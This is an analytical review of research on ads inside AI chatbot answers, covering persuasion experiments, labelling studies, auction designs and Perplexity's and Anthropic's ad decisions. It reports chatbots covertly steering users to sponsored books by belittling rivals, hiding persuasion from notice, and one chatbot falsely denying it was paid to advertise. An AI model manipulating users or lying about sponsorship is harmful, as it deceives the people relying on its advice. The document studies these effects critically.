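People choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book 20% of the time. Putting sponsored books first had little effect in either search or chat, and the difference between the two was not statistically significant. Telling the assistant to persuade people raised the share who chose a sponsored book by 34 percentage points. If persuasion turned nobody away from sponsored books, it changed the choice of nearly half of the people who would otherwise have picked an unsponsored one.

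To see how the assistants did this, Salvi and colleagues classified the tactics in each book description. Under plain persuasion, the assistants almost always praised the sponsored book glowingly, and they wrote 67 more words about it than about the others. They often tied it to the person's tastes. They rarely made outright false claims.

However, the tactics most strongly linked to people's choices were adding caveats about the other books and describing them so flatly that they sounded unappealing. This link does not prove that the tactics caused the choices, because the assistants chose which tactics to use in each conversation. A hesitant reader might have prompted more caveats and also been easier to persuade.

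Unlike a separate ad, an ad inside the assistant's answer can worsen what the assistant writes about every competing product. Other sellers then lose customers immediately, even if users never become wary of ads.

Persuasion raised the share of people who chose a sponsored book by 34 points compared with neutral chat, but by only 14 points when it was hidden. With these instructions, a company that wanted to avoid notice would have given up about 60% of the effect. That gives users some protection, but hidden persuasion was still far more effective than putting the sponsored book first.

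### Counting the people who noticed

After choosing a book, participants said whether they had perceived any bias or promotional steering. Those who said yes then named the books they thought the system had favoured. Each person's detection score was the share of the named books that were sponsored, so someone who named one sponsored book and one unsponsored book scored 50%. People who reported no bias scored zero.

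The average score under plain persuasion was only 17.9%, mostly because few people noticed any bias (22.3% reported it). Those who did usually knew which book the assistant had been promoting, as about 80% of the books they named were sponsored.

The detection rate, here the share of people who reported any bias, probably overstates how many recognised the persuasion. In the search version, 11.7% reported bias, but the books they named were sponsored only 24% of the time, barely better than guessing. Some people apparently report bias without having noticed much. Persuasion raised the detection rate by 10.6 points over search, and hidden persuasion raised it by 3 points, a difference that could be chance. Still, people who reported bias in the hidden version named the right books 68% of the time, so a few had clearly noticed the persuasion.

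The labelled version is harder to interpret. Its detection rate was only 39.9%, even though everyone had been warned and the sponsored books were labelled. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people saw the labels but did not connect them with how the assistant was arguing. Alternatively, some people may have understood the labels but not considered openly sponsored suggestions to be "bias". The researchers could have separated these explanations by also asking which books were labelled.

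### Satisfied users with second thoughts

The researchers collected two kinds of feedback that a real company might track. They asked people to rate the experience, and they offered each person $1 in place of the book they had chosen. They then explained the experiment, revealed which books were sponsored and repeated the $1 offer.

| Version | Overall experience (out of 5) | Kept the book instead of $1 | Change after the explanation |
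|---|---|---|---|
| Search placement | 3.85 | 33.1% | -1.2 points |
| Chat placement | 4.16 | 30.3% | -3.2 points |
| Persuasion | 4.16 | 37.6% | -5.2 points |
| Labelled persuasion | 4.03 | 38.8% | -5.0 points |
| Hidden persuasion | 4.08 | 38.2% | -5.2 points |

People liked every chat version better than search. Those who used chat with persuasion rated it the same as others rated chat without it, and they were about as confident that their book suited them. A company relying on these ratings would have seen no sign that its assistant was steering people.

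Similar shares of people in all five versions kept their book instead of trading it for a dollar. Salvi and colleagues conclude that persuasion produced genuine conviction, because people who had merely given in would have taken the cash. This seems too generous, given that more than 60% of participants in every version did take the dollar, although the average catalogue price was $7.40. In a pilot that offered $2, almost everyone took the money. The results suggest that people valued the promoted books about as much as books they had found with less steering, but that most did not value either very much.

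The 5-point drop after the explanation understates the reaction, because only people who had kept their book could give it up. In the persuasion version, 26 of the roughly 152 people who had kept it (one in six) now took the dollar, compared with 10 of 133 (one in 13) in the search version. These figures include people who had chosen an unsponsored book and so had less reason to change their minds. The reaction may have been stronger among people who had followed the assistant's promotion.

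The drop was just as large in the labelled version, where people already knew that the assistant would promote some books. The labels evidently left out information that mattered, because some people still changed their minds when they learned that the study was about manipulation or saw how the promotion had worked.

This is the study's best evidence that in-answer ads can damage trust, but it is indirect. The researchers measured whether people still wanted one book, and did not ask them to use the assistant again. Someone might give up the book in annoyance and still follow the assistant's next suggestion.

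### Brand names in everyday tasks

*Ads that Talk Back* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studied 179 people who were not shopping. They used a chatbot for everyday tasks such as planning trips and writing cover letters, and thought the study was about the chatbot's personality. Each session took about half an hour, including questionnaires. The researchers first released their results in 2024 and used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, which are far less capable than current models.

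The chatbot identified the topic of each request, chose a matching brand and tried to mention it favourably wherever it seemed relevant. It also built a profile of the user from earlier messages to tailor the promotion. In one example from *You probably wouldn’t notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads* (Tang and Shin, 2026), the chatbot suggested a particular calorie-tracking app to someone who had asked for a diet and exercise plan.

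Each participant was shown responses with no ads, unlabelled ads, or labelled ads. The label was a small "Sponsored" link at the bottom right of the response that opened an explanation of the ad. The two models and three versions made six groups, with only about 30 people in each.

People rated GPT-4o with unlabelled ads highest for helpfulness, credibility and relevance, above the same model without ads. This may be partly because some people mistook links to advertisers for references. According to Tang and Shin, the ads actually made the chatbot perform 3% to 4% worse on many tasks.

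At least two-thirds of the people who received ads noticed product or brand names, but fewer realised that these were ads. One person who saw LinkedIn and the course provider Coursera assumed the chatbot had mentioned them because they were popular and trustworthy. This was reasonable, since chatbots often name well-known brands without being paid to, and so ads for famous brands may be especially hard to recognise.

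Tang and colleagues report that 51.7% of people who received labelled ads noticed the label, and only a handful clicked on it. More people asked the chatbot about the ads or told it to stop than clicked. One participant asked whether it was being paid to advertise. It said no, and the participant later complained that it had lied. A false denial like this could do more lasting damage than a poorly chosen ad, because it gives users a reason to doubt anything the chatbot tells them.

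### Ads that fitted badly

The study also offers some evidence about relevance. In the groups with ads, 34 people found the promotion inconvenient during writing tasks. One participant's cover letter for a teaching job came back with an ad for the design service Canva. Another did not want product links in a cover letter but found them useful in advice about cleaning a bathroom.

GPT-3.5 handled ads less skillfully than GPT-4o. It had trouble following requests to remove ads, and one participant called it "more of a salesperson". People's views of the advertised products were 16.7% more negative with GPT-3.5.

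These reactions suggest that people can notice and resent an irrelevant ad even when it is part of the answer, so the first premise of the trust argument may hold for some of these ads. But the evidence is weak, because the researchers did not randomly assign people to relevant or irrelevant ads. GPT-3.5 also wrote worse answers overall, which could have made people more critical of its suggestions.

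People objected to promotion when it got in the way of their task. A company could use such complaints to remove its clumsiest ads, but it would learn little from them about whether the remaining ads were good for users.

### Do labelled ads reduce trust?

Tang and colleagues conclude that labelling the ads reduced trust in the chatbot. With GPT-4o, people rated the chatbot lower on every measure when its ads were labelled than when they were unlabelled. Some became openly sceptical, and one said the chatbot seemed to be looking for ways to sell things.

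People still rated GPT-4o with labelled ads as more helpful and credible than GPT-4o with no ads, and they tended to trust it more. The labels removed only some of the advantage that GPT-4o had with hidden ads.

Even the difference between labelled and unlabelled ads is uncertain. When the researchers sorted participants' written answers to the question "Do you trust the chatbot?", they found no statistically significant differences among the six groups. Overall, 67% of participants said they trusted it. Each version had only about 60 people, counting both models together, so the study had a good chance of detecting a drop in that share only if it was about 25 percentage points or more. It would probably have missed a smaller drop, which could still matter a great deal to a company with a billion users.

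*Monetizing the Conversation* (Zhuang, Chen and Wan, 2026), a paper from the information systems conference PACIS, reports two online experiments. They tested text and image ads above, below, beside and inside a chatbot's answers. Adding ads did not reduce people's satisfaction or trust.

The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Zhuang and colleagues studied the effect of adding ads to a chatbot. The earlier study also found no loss of trust from adding ads to GPT-4o. Its negative result about labels comes from comparing two chatbots that both had ads.

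The format of the ads may also matter, with trust most at risk when an ad is both part of the answer and recognisable as paid, as the labelled ads in the 2024 study were. In the PACIS experiments, most placements kept the ad outside the answer, and people seldom recognised the ads inside it, although they remembered the brands. This explanation fits the results, but the studies also used different chatbots and tasks. A proper test of it would vary placement and labelling in the same experiment.

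The timing of the questions may matter too. In the 2024 study, most of the criticism came only after the survey began asking about products and ads, and the book buyers had second thoughts only after the researchers explained what had happened. In both cases, people had already used the chatbot and formed an opinion of it before someone pointed out the promotion. A news report about hidden ads could similarly affect many users at once, including those who had seen only relevant ads.

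### Labels, warnings and what people do with them

In the book experiment, the label and warning reduced the share of people who chose a sponsored book by 5.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign that existing disclosure rules may not protect users of AI assistants.

Their result is also consistent with a larger benefit from labelling. Persuasion added 34.4 points compared with neutral chat, so a reduction of 5.7 points is about 17% of the effect. The margin of error runs from a reduction of 15.2 points, or 44% of the effect, to an increase of 3.8 points. The researchers also ran the unlabelled version in January and the labelled one in February, with separate rounds of recruitment, which makes a small difference between the two groups harder to interpret.

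Warnings have worked better against political persuasion. In two experiments reported in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), about 3,200 people talked to a chatbot that tried to change one of their attitudes or beliefs. Warning them beforehand reduced the chatbot's effect by about 46%. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) also found that a chatbot changed people's policy views less if they knew in advance that it was trying to persuade them.

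The difference may arise because a "Sponsored" label identifies a product, whereas these warnings concern what the chatbot is trying to do. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the book buyers had also been warned that the chatbot would promote some products. People may also find it easier to resist political arguments because they already have opinions about politics. Someone who distrusts an assistant's praise for an unfamiliar novel has little other information to judge it by, and loses little by following the advice. If this is right, labels should work better for products that users already know well.

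A warning can also reduce trust without offering much protection. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) describes an experiment with 2,610 people and a sycophantic assistant, one that tends to flatter users and agree with them. A label that only identified the assistant as AI made no difference. Explicit warnings about its sycophancy lowered people's trust in it and their willingness to return by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations, a small effect, but did little to reduce the influence of its advice.

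If warnings about ads worked the same way, a company that used clear ones would lose some trust and its users would gain little. A company with faint labels would avoid that loss, so competition might favour the labels users are least likely to notice. A rule requiring the same clear label from every company would remove that advantage but would not make the label more effective.

A label can only help if people notice it. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, 79.1% of participants remembered a notice about the chatbot's intent shown before the conversation, while 51.7% remembered the small link in the corner of a response. This suggests that position and prominence matter. OpenAI could easily test this on the ads it shows separately from answers. Search Engine Roundtable's *ChatGPT Ads Drops Sponsored Label For Ad Label* (2026) reports that the label on those ads changed from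 "Sponsored" to "Ad" and moved to the right in June 2026.

Both percentages rely on people's memories, which can be wrong. In the same transparency experiment, 29.5% of people who had seen no label identifying the chatbot as AI said they had seen one. Some who said they noticed the "Sponsored" link may have been mistaken in the same way, so the true share could be well below half.

### Short sessions and cheap books

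Both main experiments covered a single session, so they could not show whether people gradually learn to recognise in-answer ads. Regular users might get better at it, especially if the same brands keep appearing. They might also come to rely on an assistant that is usually helpful and check its suggestions less often.

People may also encounter much less promotion in everyday use. The chatbot in the 2024 study promoted products about eight times per conversation, which few companies would be likely to copy. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) describes a longer test in ordinary use, in which researchers set up an assistant to argue covertly for one side of the debate over a universal basic income. Of the 1,422 people assigned to this version, only 44% ever had a conversation in which it did so. Occasional ads would probably influence fewer choices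 than constant ones, but each might be harder to recognise because users would see fewer examples.

The stakes were also low. A poor choice of novel wastes little money, and most participants were willing to trade theirs for a dollar. People choosing a laptop or a loan might compare more options and notice more of the assistant's bias. If they missed it, they would lose far more money.

Neither experiment deliberately varied the relevance of the ads and then measured trust later, which is the most important gap for the ranking argument. The book experiment kept relevance the same on average, and in the 2024 study it varied by accident. A follow-up could adapt the design of Google's long-term experiments by randomly assigning shoppers to see relevant in-answer ads, irrelevant ones or none. A week later, everyone would use the same assistant without ads, and the researchers would compare how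 often each group took the assistant's first recommendation.

Such a study would need about 1,500 people in each group, nearly four times as many as in the book experiment, to have a good chance of detecting a fall from 60% to 55%. Telling half of each group about the ads before the second session would also show whether trust falls only when people know they have seen ads.

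## Auctions that place ads in the generated text

The chatbots in these experiments promoted products that researchers had picked. A company that sold ads in its chatbot's answers would have to choose among advertisers, and several research groups have designed auctions for this. Their auctions favour relevant ads, but most measure relevance or quality by comparing texts. An ad that fits the surrounding text well may suit the reader, or it may go unnoticed.

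### A lottery for each passage

Hajiaghayi, Lahaie and colleagues (2024), in *Ad Auctions for LLMs via Retrieval Augmented Generation*, proposed the segment auction. (Lahaie also co-wrote the 2007 study of relevance weights.) It builds on retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system looks up documents related to a question and gives them to a language model to use in its answer. The segment auction looks up ads instead. It divides the answer into segments, such as sentences or paragraphs, and draws one ad for each. The model then writes a passage that mentions the product and links to it. Each ad's chance of winning a segment is:

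chance of winning = (bid × relevance) ÷ (sum of bid × relevance for all ads)

Suppose advertisers A and B again bid $4 and $2 a click. Their ads have relevance scores of 0.2 and 0.5, in the same ratio as their CTRs in the earlier example. Multiplying each bid by its ad's relevance score gives 0.8 for A and 1.0 for B. A keyword auction with a relevance weight of 1 would always show B, while the segment auction shows A, the less relevant ad, 44% of the time.

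A platform could raise the relevance weight here too. A's share would fall to 24% at a weight of 2 and to 11% at a weight of 3. A small change in the weight can push an ad out of a position in a keyword auction, but in a lottery it only makes the ad rarer. Weak ads also take a larger combined share when there are more of them. Ten advertisers like A competing with B would together take 89% of the segments, although B would beat each of them in a keyword auction.

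### What advertisers pay, and what the auction maximizes

To run the lottery, the auction multiplies each ad's score by a random number and picks the highest result. The winner pays, per click, the lowest bid that would still have won with the same random numbers. This is a second-price auction with noise added, so advertisers do best by bidding what a click is worth to them. If S is an ad's own bid × relevance and R is the total for its rivals, its expected payment per click is:

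(R ÷ relevance) × [ln((S + R) ÷ R) − S ÷ (S + R)]

This average includes the draws the ad loses, in which it pays nothing. Dividing by the chance of winning gives an average price of $1.61 a click for A and 74 cents for B. With the earlier CTRs of 2% and 5%, the platform would earn about $35 per thousand showings, compared with $80 in the keyword auction. Clicks would fall from 50 to 37. Revenue falls further than clicks because the random numbers often put the winner far ahead of the runner-up, which lowers the price.

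Hajiaghayi and colleagues accept this randomness because they start from the way retrieval systems already pick documents. They conclude that this kind of random selection serves a goal they call "logarithmic social welfare". It is the product of all the ads' chances of winning, each raised to the power of that ad's value per click times its relevance. The product is zero if any ad with some value and some relevance has no chance of winning.

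The paper says this goal balances efficiency and fairness, but the fairness is between advertisers, and users are considered only through the relevance scores. The goal also rules out a relevance threshold, since excluding even one slightly relevant ad would reduce welfare to zero. Hajiaghayi and colleagues suggest that later work could add minimum prices to protect the quality of answers.

### Selling ads in a book recommendation

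The auction was tested on one request, for books similar to *To Kill a Mockingbird*. GPT-4 Turbo answered in three sentences, each with an ad from one of four fictional companies. BookHaven, an online bookshop, had a relevance of 0.87 and a 54% chance of winning each sentence. A maker of electronic devices, a wholesale store and a coffee chain shared the other 46%. In another test, 11 companies made equal bids. BookHaven's chance fell to about 21%, while two aircraft makers had a combined chance of 15%.

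The researchers also ran a version that ignored relevance. In three sets of tests, it lowered the total relevance of the ads by 17% to 21% and raised reported revenue by 2% to 9%. The reported revenue seems to be the price per click, with no allowance for how often people click, because the payment formula reproduces the paper's figures only on that reading. If clicks are proportional to relevance, as the paper assumes, the same formula implies that ignoring relevance would reduce revenue by roughly 2% to 15%.

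The researchers scored the quality of an answer from 0 to 1, based on how similar its meaning was to that of an answer without ads.

| Version | Similarity to the answer without ads |
|---|---|
| Three ads written into the answer together | 0.715 |
| Segment auction, one ad per sentence | 0.700 |
| Same, but ignoring relevance | 0.698 |
| Ads added after the answer | 0.671 |

The measure hardly changed when the ads became a fifth less relevant. It changed more when the ads came after the answer, where users could most easily have skipped them. This may be partly because these ads were full advertising texts rather than short mentions. Even so, a company that relied on this score would conclude that separate ads were the worst option for users.

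The design includes a link for each ad but does not require a label, and the researchers' prompt told the model to connect the answer and the ad "very naturally". In one sample answer, the third sentence praised BookHaven's shipping and returns policy without naming the shop. The researchers saw this omission as a possible advantage, because a user who kept seeing links to the same shop might think the model was trying to advertise instead of answering. But the user would be right to think so, and leaving out the shop's name makes the advertising harder to recognize.

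### Letting unsponsored text compete

The segment auction puts an ad in every segment, even when none fits. Han and Dai (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Quality-Preserving LLM Advertising*, let the unsponsored text compete as well. An ad qualifies only if its bid × relevance is at least the value the platform assigns to the text the ad would replace. If that value were 0.9 in the example above, A's ad would not qualify. B's would, and it would then enter a lottery against the unsponsored text.

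In a test with a question about visiting Hawaii, this rule excluded NovaSkin, a fictional skincare brand that had appeared in the travel advice under the original auction. NovaSkin had bid 2 and would have needed to bid about 3.4 to be included. Like Google's minimum score, the rule lets a poorly matched advertiser appear if it bids enough.

Han and Dai report that all three versions of their design earned more revenue per ad than the segment auction, but their answers contained about two ads on average instead of three. Multiplying these figures suggests that one version earned about 4% more per answer than the segment auction, and the other two earned 14% and 19% less. A platform might accept lower revenue to protect users' attention, but the model doesn't include any later benefit from doing so. Han and Dai also chose the value of unsponsored text themselves, and propose learning it from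 users' behaviour in future.

### Scoring the answer and the ad together

Mordo, Tennenholtz and Kurland (2024), in *Sponsored Question Answering*, start with an answer written without regard to money. The platform combines it with each candidate ad to produce a set of sponsored answers, and each advertiser bids to have its version shown. The score is:

score = benefit to the user + bid

Suppose advertiser A bids 10 cents for an answer worth 2 cents to the user, and advertiser B bids 8 cents for one worth 6 cents. Adding each bid to the answer's value to the user gives B a score of 14 and A a score of 12, so B wins. B pays 6 cents, just enough to match A's score. In this auction, too, advertisers do best by bidding their true value.

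This rule resembles Abrams and Schwarz's harm charge, but Mordo and colleagues count the benefit to the user directly instead of the platform's later losses. In principle, a bad recommendation therefore lowers the score even if nobody complains. However, their platform always shows a sponsored answer, even when the original would be better for the user.

The larger problem is measuring the benefit. For their mathematical analysis, Mordo and colleagues assume that users want the sponsored answer to resemble the original, and compare how often each word appears in the two texts. This comparison may not reflect how much a change matters to the user. Suppose a 100-word answer recommends a hotel in Lisbon, and a rival pays to replace that hotel's name with its own, where both names are one word long. The two answers would share 99 words and get almost the same score, but the guest would end up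 in a different hotel.

The authors say that platforms should explicitly mark sponsored answers and let users choose to see only the original answers. These measures would give users some protection that the score does not.

### Finished ads between paragraphs

*Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design in which the model writes its answer first, and the platform then inserts finished ads between sentences or paragraphs without changing the answer's wording. The platform can check each ad in advance and mark it clearly, so these ads are more like separate ads than recommendations in the assistant's voice.

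Advertisers bid on broad categories, such as hotels or electronics, and never see the conversation. The platform estimates how well each category fits each position in the answer and multiplies the bids by that fit. In the paper's example, an electronics seller bids 20 for a place in some travel advice, but its fit is 0.25, so its bid counts as 5. A travel company with a perfect fit of 1 can win with any bid above 5, and it pays 5, the value of the ad it displaces.

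In a test of measures of fit, 36 people in China rated 310 combinations of ad category and position. Ratings by the best language models had a rank correlation of about 0.66 with the human average, compared with 0.27 to 0.31 for measures based on embeddings. The segment auction also uses embeddings, so its relevance scores may be a weak guide to which ads people find suitable, although it uses a different model and compares ads with questions rather than with positions. *LERA* (2026) addresses a similar weakness by adding a language model's estimate of relevance to the retrieval step.

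Xu and colleagues count only the gains of advertisers and the platform as welfare. Their platform also decides in advance how many ads to insert. If that number is two, an answer about grief gets two ads, however badly they fit. The paper leaves aligning the platform's goals with users' trust to future work.

| Design | What it uses to judge relevance or quality | Does harm to users count? | Does later trust count? | Label |
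|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segment auction | Similarity of the ad to the question | No | No | Not required |
| Version with competing unsponsored text | Same | Partly, as the value of the text replaced | No | Not required |
| Sponsored question answering | Similarity to the original answer | Yes, as a lower benefit to the user | No | Recommended |
| Insertion of finished ads | Fit between the ad's category and its position | No | No | Part of the design |

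### When a good fit helps the reader

The designers have a reasonable case that matching ads to the surrounding text also helps readers. Xu and colleagues point out that an ad for transport is more useful and less disruptive beside a paragraph about transport than beside one about hotels. In *NaiAD*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026) argue that ads tacked on to an answer interrupt the conversation and work less well for advertisers. They say ads within the answer can be helpful and clearly labelled, and compare good ones to the sponsored segments that skilled video creators work into their programmes.

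This case is strongest when an ad fits the answer's topic and its position in the answer, since someone planning a trip to Hawaii probably wants somewhere to stay. It is weaker for fit of wording and tone, which can make an unsuitable product seem to belong in the answer. Zhang and colleagues built a collection of about 59,000 answers containing ads and identified four ways in which models connect a question to a product. One is to identify the emotion behind the question and present the product as relief. For example, a student who asks how to cope with exam nerves might get a sympathetic answer that ends by suggesting an expensive scented candle.

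That answer could score well on both of the collection's measures of user benefit, which are whether the response addresses the question and whether it reads coherently. Neither covers whether the candle is worth buying. Zhang and colleagues found that training a model on their best examples improved its scores for both users and advertisers, but this shows a shared gain only as far as the user scores reflect what users need.

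Ranking by clicks does not separate the two kinds of fit either. In *LLM-Auction*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained a model at the Chinese shopping company Alibaba to write answers that maximize bids multiplied by predicted clicks, with penalties for too many ads and for formatting errors. In a simulation with language models as users, it earned about twice as much per question as the segment auction while showing fewer ads, and the share of ads clicked rose from 44% to 76%. The researchers attribute the higher click rates to better matching and to "native presentation", meaning the ads read as part of the answer.

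A model trained this way can learn any wording that attracts clicks, including the unflattering descriptions of rival products that appeared in the book experiment. Zhao and colleagues note that their training could also reward credibility and trust, but does not yet. The ads in their test carried visible markers so the simulated users could recognise them. Without those markers, the model might also have learned to hide the ads.

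A platform could keep much of the benefit of good matching by scoring an ad's topic and position before the model writes anything, then labelling the ad and leaving its wording unchanged. It could also measure how often people recognise the ads as ads, alongside how well the ads fit the text. If changes that improved the fit also made people less likely to recognise the ads, some of the improvement would probably come from concealing them.

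Xu and colleagues surveyed 48 people in April 2025 and found that concealed ads worried them more than poorly matched ones. When describing their concerns, 38% mentioned trust and objectivity, and 13% mentioned relevance and a smooth experience. Ads in a model's answers would be unacceptable to 65% of respondents and acceptable to 4%. The sample was too small and too highly educated to represent users in general.

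### Why companies keep ads out of the text

*Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* treats this kind of promotion as a change to the process that produces an answer, rather than as something placed on a page. It measures commercial influence as the chance that the assistant recommends a product with the change, minus the chance without it. If an assistant would recommend a hotel in 10% of answers without payment and in 44% with it, the influence is 34 percentage points. A user who saw a "Sponsored" label would know that the hotel had paid, but not which hotel the assistant would otherwise have named.

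The paper distinguishes four kinds of influence: mentioning a product, framing a topic, steering what the user does next, and shaping preferences over many conversations. Auction designers have mostly tried to sell mentions. But an ad in the material that a model reads before writing can affect the framing of the whole passage. An answer about buying a car could emphasise the advantages of electric vehicles, without naming any brand, because their makers had paid. No single sentence would be the ad, so there would be nothing obvious to label. To detect this influence, an outside auditor would need the platform's search index and ranking scores, which companies rarely share.

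As of May 2026, the paper had found no public documentation of a working system that openly auctions places in generated text. Companies had instead adapted their existing ad systems. According to the paper, they were cautious because once payment influences the writing, it is hard to say where an ad begins and ends, to disclose it and to check its effects.

This explanation is plausible, but it rests on public descriptions of the systems rather than companies' own accounts of their motives. Separate ads are also simpler to sell, because advertisers can use their existing campaigns and payment methods. The law is another reason to keep ads separate. Xu and colleagues cite a US Federal Trade Commission policy that treats ads as deceptive if they mislead people into thinking they are independent or impartial. These reasons apply to relevant ads as much as to irrelevant ones, so a higher relevance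 weight would not remove them.

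## Perplexity's withdrawal from ads and Anthropic's refusal

Two AI companies have decided against selling ads, even outside their assistants' text. Perplexity, which runs an AI search engine, tried labelled ads for about a year and then dropped them. Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, has chosen not to have any. Perplexity's executives feared that ads of any kind make users doubt the answers, and Anthropic argues that ads change the company's own goals. If either is right, better ranking can't solve the problem, because it only changes which ads people see.

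### Sponsored questions

Perplexity lists related questions below each answer, and it decided to let brands pay to suggest one. Its chief business officer, Dmitry Shevelenko, described the plan in S&P Global Market Intelligence's *Perplexity AI aims to move search past links to provide answers* (2024). Someone researching handbags might see a question about why Chanel has such enduring appeal, and Perplexity would answer it as if the user had thought of it. Shevelenko hoped users would prefer a version with ads to one without them, a goal he called "a very high bar".

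Perplexity began showing ads in the United States in November 2024. Goodwin's *Perplexity begins testing ads as sponsored follow-up questions* reports that the ads were follow-up questions labeled "sponsored", with answers generated by Perplexity's system. The company said subscriptions alone would not bring in enough money to share with the publishers whose pages it used. MediaPost's *Perplexity Begins Testing AI Engine Sponsored Ads With Major Brands* adds that brands paid for every thousand views of a question, whether or not anyone clicked, and could not write or edit the answers.

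Advertisers may still have had some control over the answers. In a 2024 pitch deck, Perplexity told them that answers to their sponsored questions would be "approved ahead of time" and could be locked. The power to reject an answer would let a brand influence it without writing it. The deck predates the launch, so Perplexity may have dropped this offer. The choice of question also matters, since even an honest answer about Chanel's enduring appeal is likely to flatter Chanel.

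Sponsored questions fell between separate ads and in-answer ads. The paid question appeared outside the original answer, and users could skip it, but anyone who clicked it got a new answer that read like any other Perplexity answer.

Perplexity's head of advertising, Taz Patel, said that relevance, not bids or budgets, was the most important factor in choosing an ad. In the ranking formula, that would mean a relevance weight so high that bids hardly count. AdExchanger's *A Peek Behind The Curtain At Perplexity’s Nascent But Growing Ads Business* gives the example of a search for the best ice cream, which led to a sponsored question about whether Whole Foods Market, a grocery chain, sold freshly made desserts, cookies and sweets.

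This ad was on topic, but it would not have helped much in choosing an ice cream. Perplexity had few ads to choose from, because it had fewer than a dozen advertisers at the time and the pitch deck had offered the first ones exclusive rights to a category until the end of 2024. The trial is better evidence about labelled ads on roughly the right subject than about ads that users would have found really useful.

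### Why Perplexity stopped

Patel left in August 2025. In October, Perplexity stopped accepting new advertisers, though MediaPost's *Perplexity Stops Accepting New Advertisers* reports that existing ads were still running. Gizmodo's *Perplexity Executives Think Ads Will Butcher Trust in AI* says those ads were phased out in late 2025. The Financial Times reported the company's reasons in February 2026. An unnamed executive said that people will keep using Perplexity and pay for it only if they believe they are getting the best possible answer, and that with ads "a user would just start doubting everything". Goodwin's *Perplexity stops testing advertising* reports that another executive said the company might "never ever need to do ads".

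Perplexity published no measurements to support this, and it had other reasons to stop selling ads. Buyers told Digiday in *Perplexity has offered ads for half a year* that it had too few users and had not shown that its ads paid off. EMARKETER's *Perplexity steps away from its advertising goals without measurable monetization results* reports that two other buyers had trouble measuring clicks and returns. Perplexity also limited the number of advertisers itself, admitting fewer than 0.5% of the brands that applied, according to Campaign Asia's *Perplexity pulls the plug on ads, citing trust concerns for AI*.

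Ads brought in only $20,000 of Perplexity's $34 million in revenue in 2024, according to TipRanks' *Why Perplexity Has Stopped Accepting New Advertisers*. The ads ran for about seven weeks of that year, but even then few people can have seen them. If Perplexity charged $10 per thousand views, $20,000 would have bought two million views, while the company was handling about 100 million searches a week. That is roughly one ad per 350 searches, and a higher price would mean even fewer ads. At that rate, most users could have learned little about the quality of the ads.

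Unlike the 2009 model, the executives' worry does not depend on such learning. They thought users would doubt the answers simply because they knew someone was paying. An incident at OpenAI suggests that users can become suspicious even when no one is paying. AdExchanger's *Can AI Chatbots Run Ads Without Losing Consumer Trust?* reports that in December 2025, OpenAI removed unpaid promotional content from ChatGPT after users objected that it looked like advertising. But the users who complained may have been a small minority, and their complaints do not show that people relied on ChatGPT any less.

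### Anthropic's case against all ads

Anthropic's *Claude is a space to think*, published on February 4, 2026, rules out sponsored links beside conversations, advertisers' influence on answers, and product placements that users have not asked for. Anthropic says that people expect to sort paid results from unpaid ones on a search page, but that they tell an assistant far more about themselves. It analyzed conversations with Claude and found that an "appreciable portion" were sensitive or deeply personal.

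Its main example is a user who mentions having trouble sleeping. An assistant without ads would explore causes such as stress or habits, while one with ads would also have a reason to look for something to sell. Helping the user and making a sale often lead to the same advice, but when they don't, the user can't easily tell which aim produced it. Anthropic adds that researchers don't fully understand how the goals they set for a model turn into behaviour, so training a model in a company that depends on ads could have unpredictable results.

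This example concerns ads that influence answers, which OpenAI also rules out. Anthropic objects to ads kept separate from answers for a different reason. They reward a company for keeping people in the app and bringing them back, even though the most useful conversation may be a short one. Making ads more relevant does not remove this incentive and may strengthen it, because a company that earns more from each well-matched ad gains more from each extra conversation.

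Ads reward a company for extra use more directly than subscriptions do. A subscriber who pays $20 a month brings in the same amount after 50 questions or 500, and the extra 450 cost the company money to answer. With ads, each extra question is another chance to earn money. But a subscription company also needs people to come back, because those who stop using a service eventually cancel. Anthropic's claim that Claude's "only incentive is to give a helpful answer" therefore goes too far. OpenAI says it does not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT, CMOtech reports, but outsiders can't check this.

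Anthropic concedes that more transparent ads, or ads that users choose to see, might avoid some of these problems. It still rejects them because it believes advertising tends to expand once a company's revenue targets depend on it. Within months of introducing ads in ChatGPT, OpenAI relaxed some of its limits and added new formats, which fits this prediction, though Google's cuts to its search ads on phones partly contradict it.

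Anthropic has a commercial interest in the contrast with OpenAI. It earns its money from business contracts and subscriptions, so it gives up less by refusing ads than a company with a billion mostly free users would. It also used its promise not to show ads to attract customers, in a Super Bowl campaign whose tagline, according to Forrester's *What Consumers Actually Think About Ads In ChatGPT*, was "Ads are coming to AI. But not to Claude." Claude's daily users rose by 11% after the game, according to bank data cited in EMARKETER's *Perplexity’s retreat from ads marks a split on AI monetization models*. Any prominent campaign might have produced some of that increase.

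None of this makes the argument wrong, and Anthropic could lose customers if it broke such a public promise. But the promise has limits. Anthropic says it will be transparent if it needs to "revisit this approach", and it wants Claude to handle purchases and bookings for users who ask. It does not say whether it would take a commission on them, and a commission would give it a reason to favour some sellers over others. Perplexity takes no commission on the purchases people make through its shopping features, according to Goodwin.

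### Ads as a way to pay for free access

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the Super Bowl campaign funny but "clearly dishonest", because OpenAI would never run ads the way the campaign showed them. PPC Land's *Anthropic drops millions on Super Bowl ad savaging OpenAI's ChatGPT ad pivot* quotes him as saying Anthropic serves "an expensive product to rich people", and that more Texans use ChatGPT for free than people in the United States use Claude. He had a point about the campaign, since ChatGPT's ads appear below the answer, but Anthropic's written statement also covers ads placed there. The remark about rich people is less fair, because Claude also has a free version.

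OpenAI's main argument is that ads let it offer more to people who do not pay. The Facebook experiment gives this some support, since any harm from ads there was small compared with the value of the service. If the same were true of an assistant, people would be far better off having it with ads than not having it. However, the alternative to ads is often a free version with tighter limits, so the harm from ads should be compared with the value of the extra messages they fund.

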